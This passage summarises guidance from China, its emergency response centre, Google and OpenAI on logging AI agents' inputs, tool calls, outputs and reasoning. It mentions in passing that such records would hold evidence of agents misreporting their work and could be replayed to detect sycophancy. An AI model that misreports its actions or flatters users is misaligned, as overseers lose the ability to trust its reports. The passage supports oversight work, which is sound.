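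Guidance on agents increasingly calls for fuller records. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls on operators of large-model services to log both system and user activity, and the country's computer emergency response centre recommends a complete audit mechanism for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Google advises recording inputs, tool calls, their parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. These records would contain most of the evidence of misreporting. They could also be replayed to check for sycophancy if the operator kept the old model.

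OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions so they can check its work without approving every step. The lean log would already contain the entries needed for this ledger.
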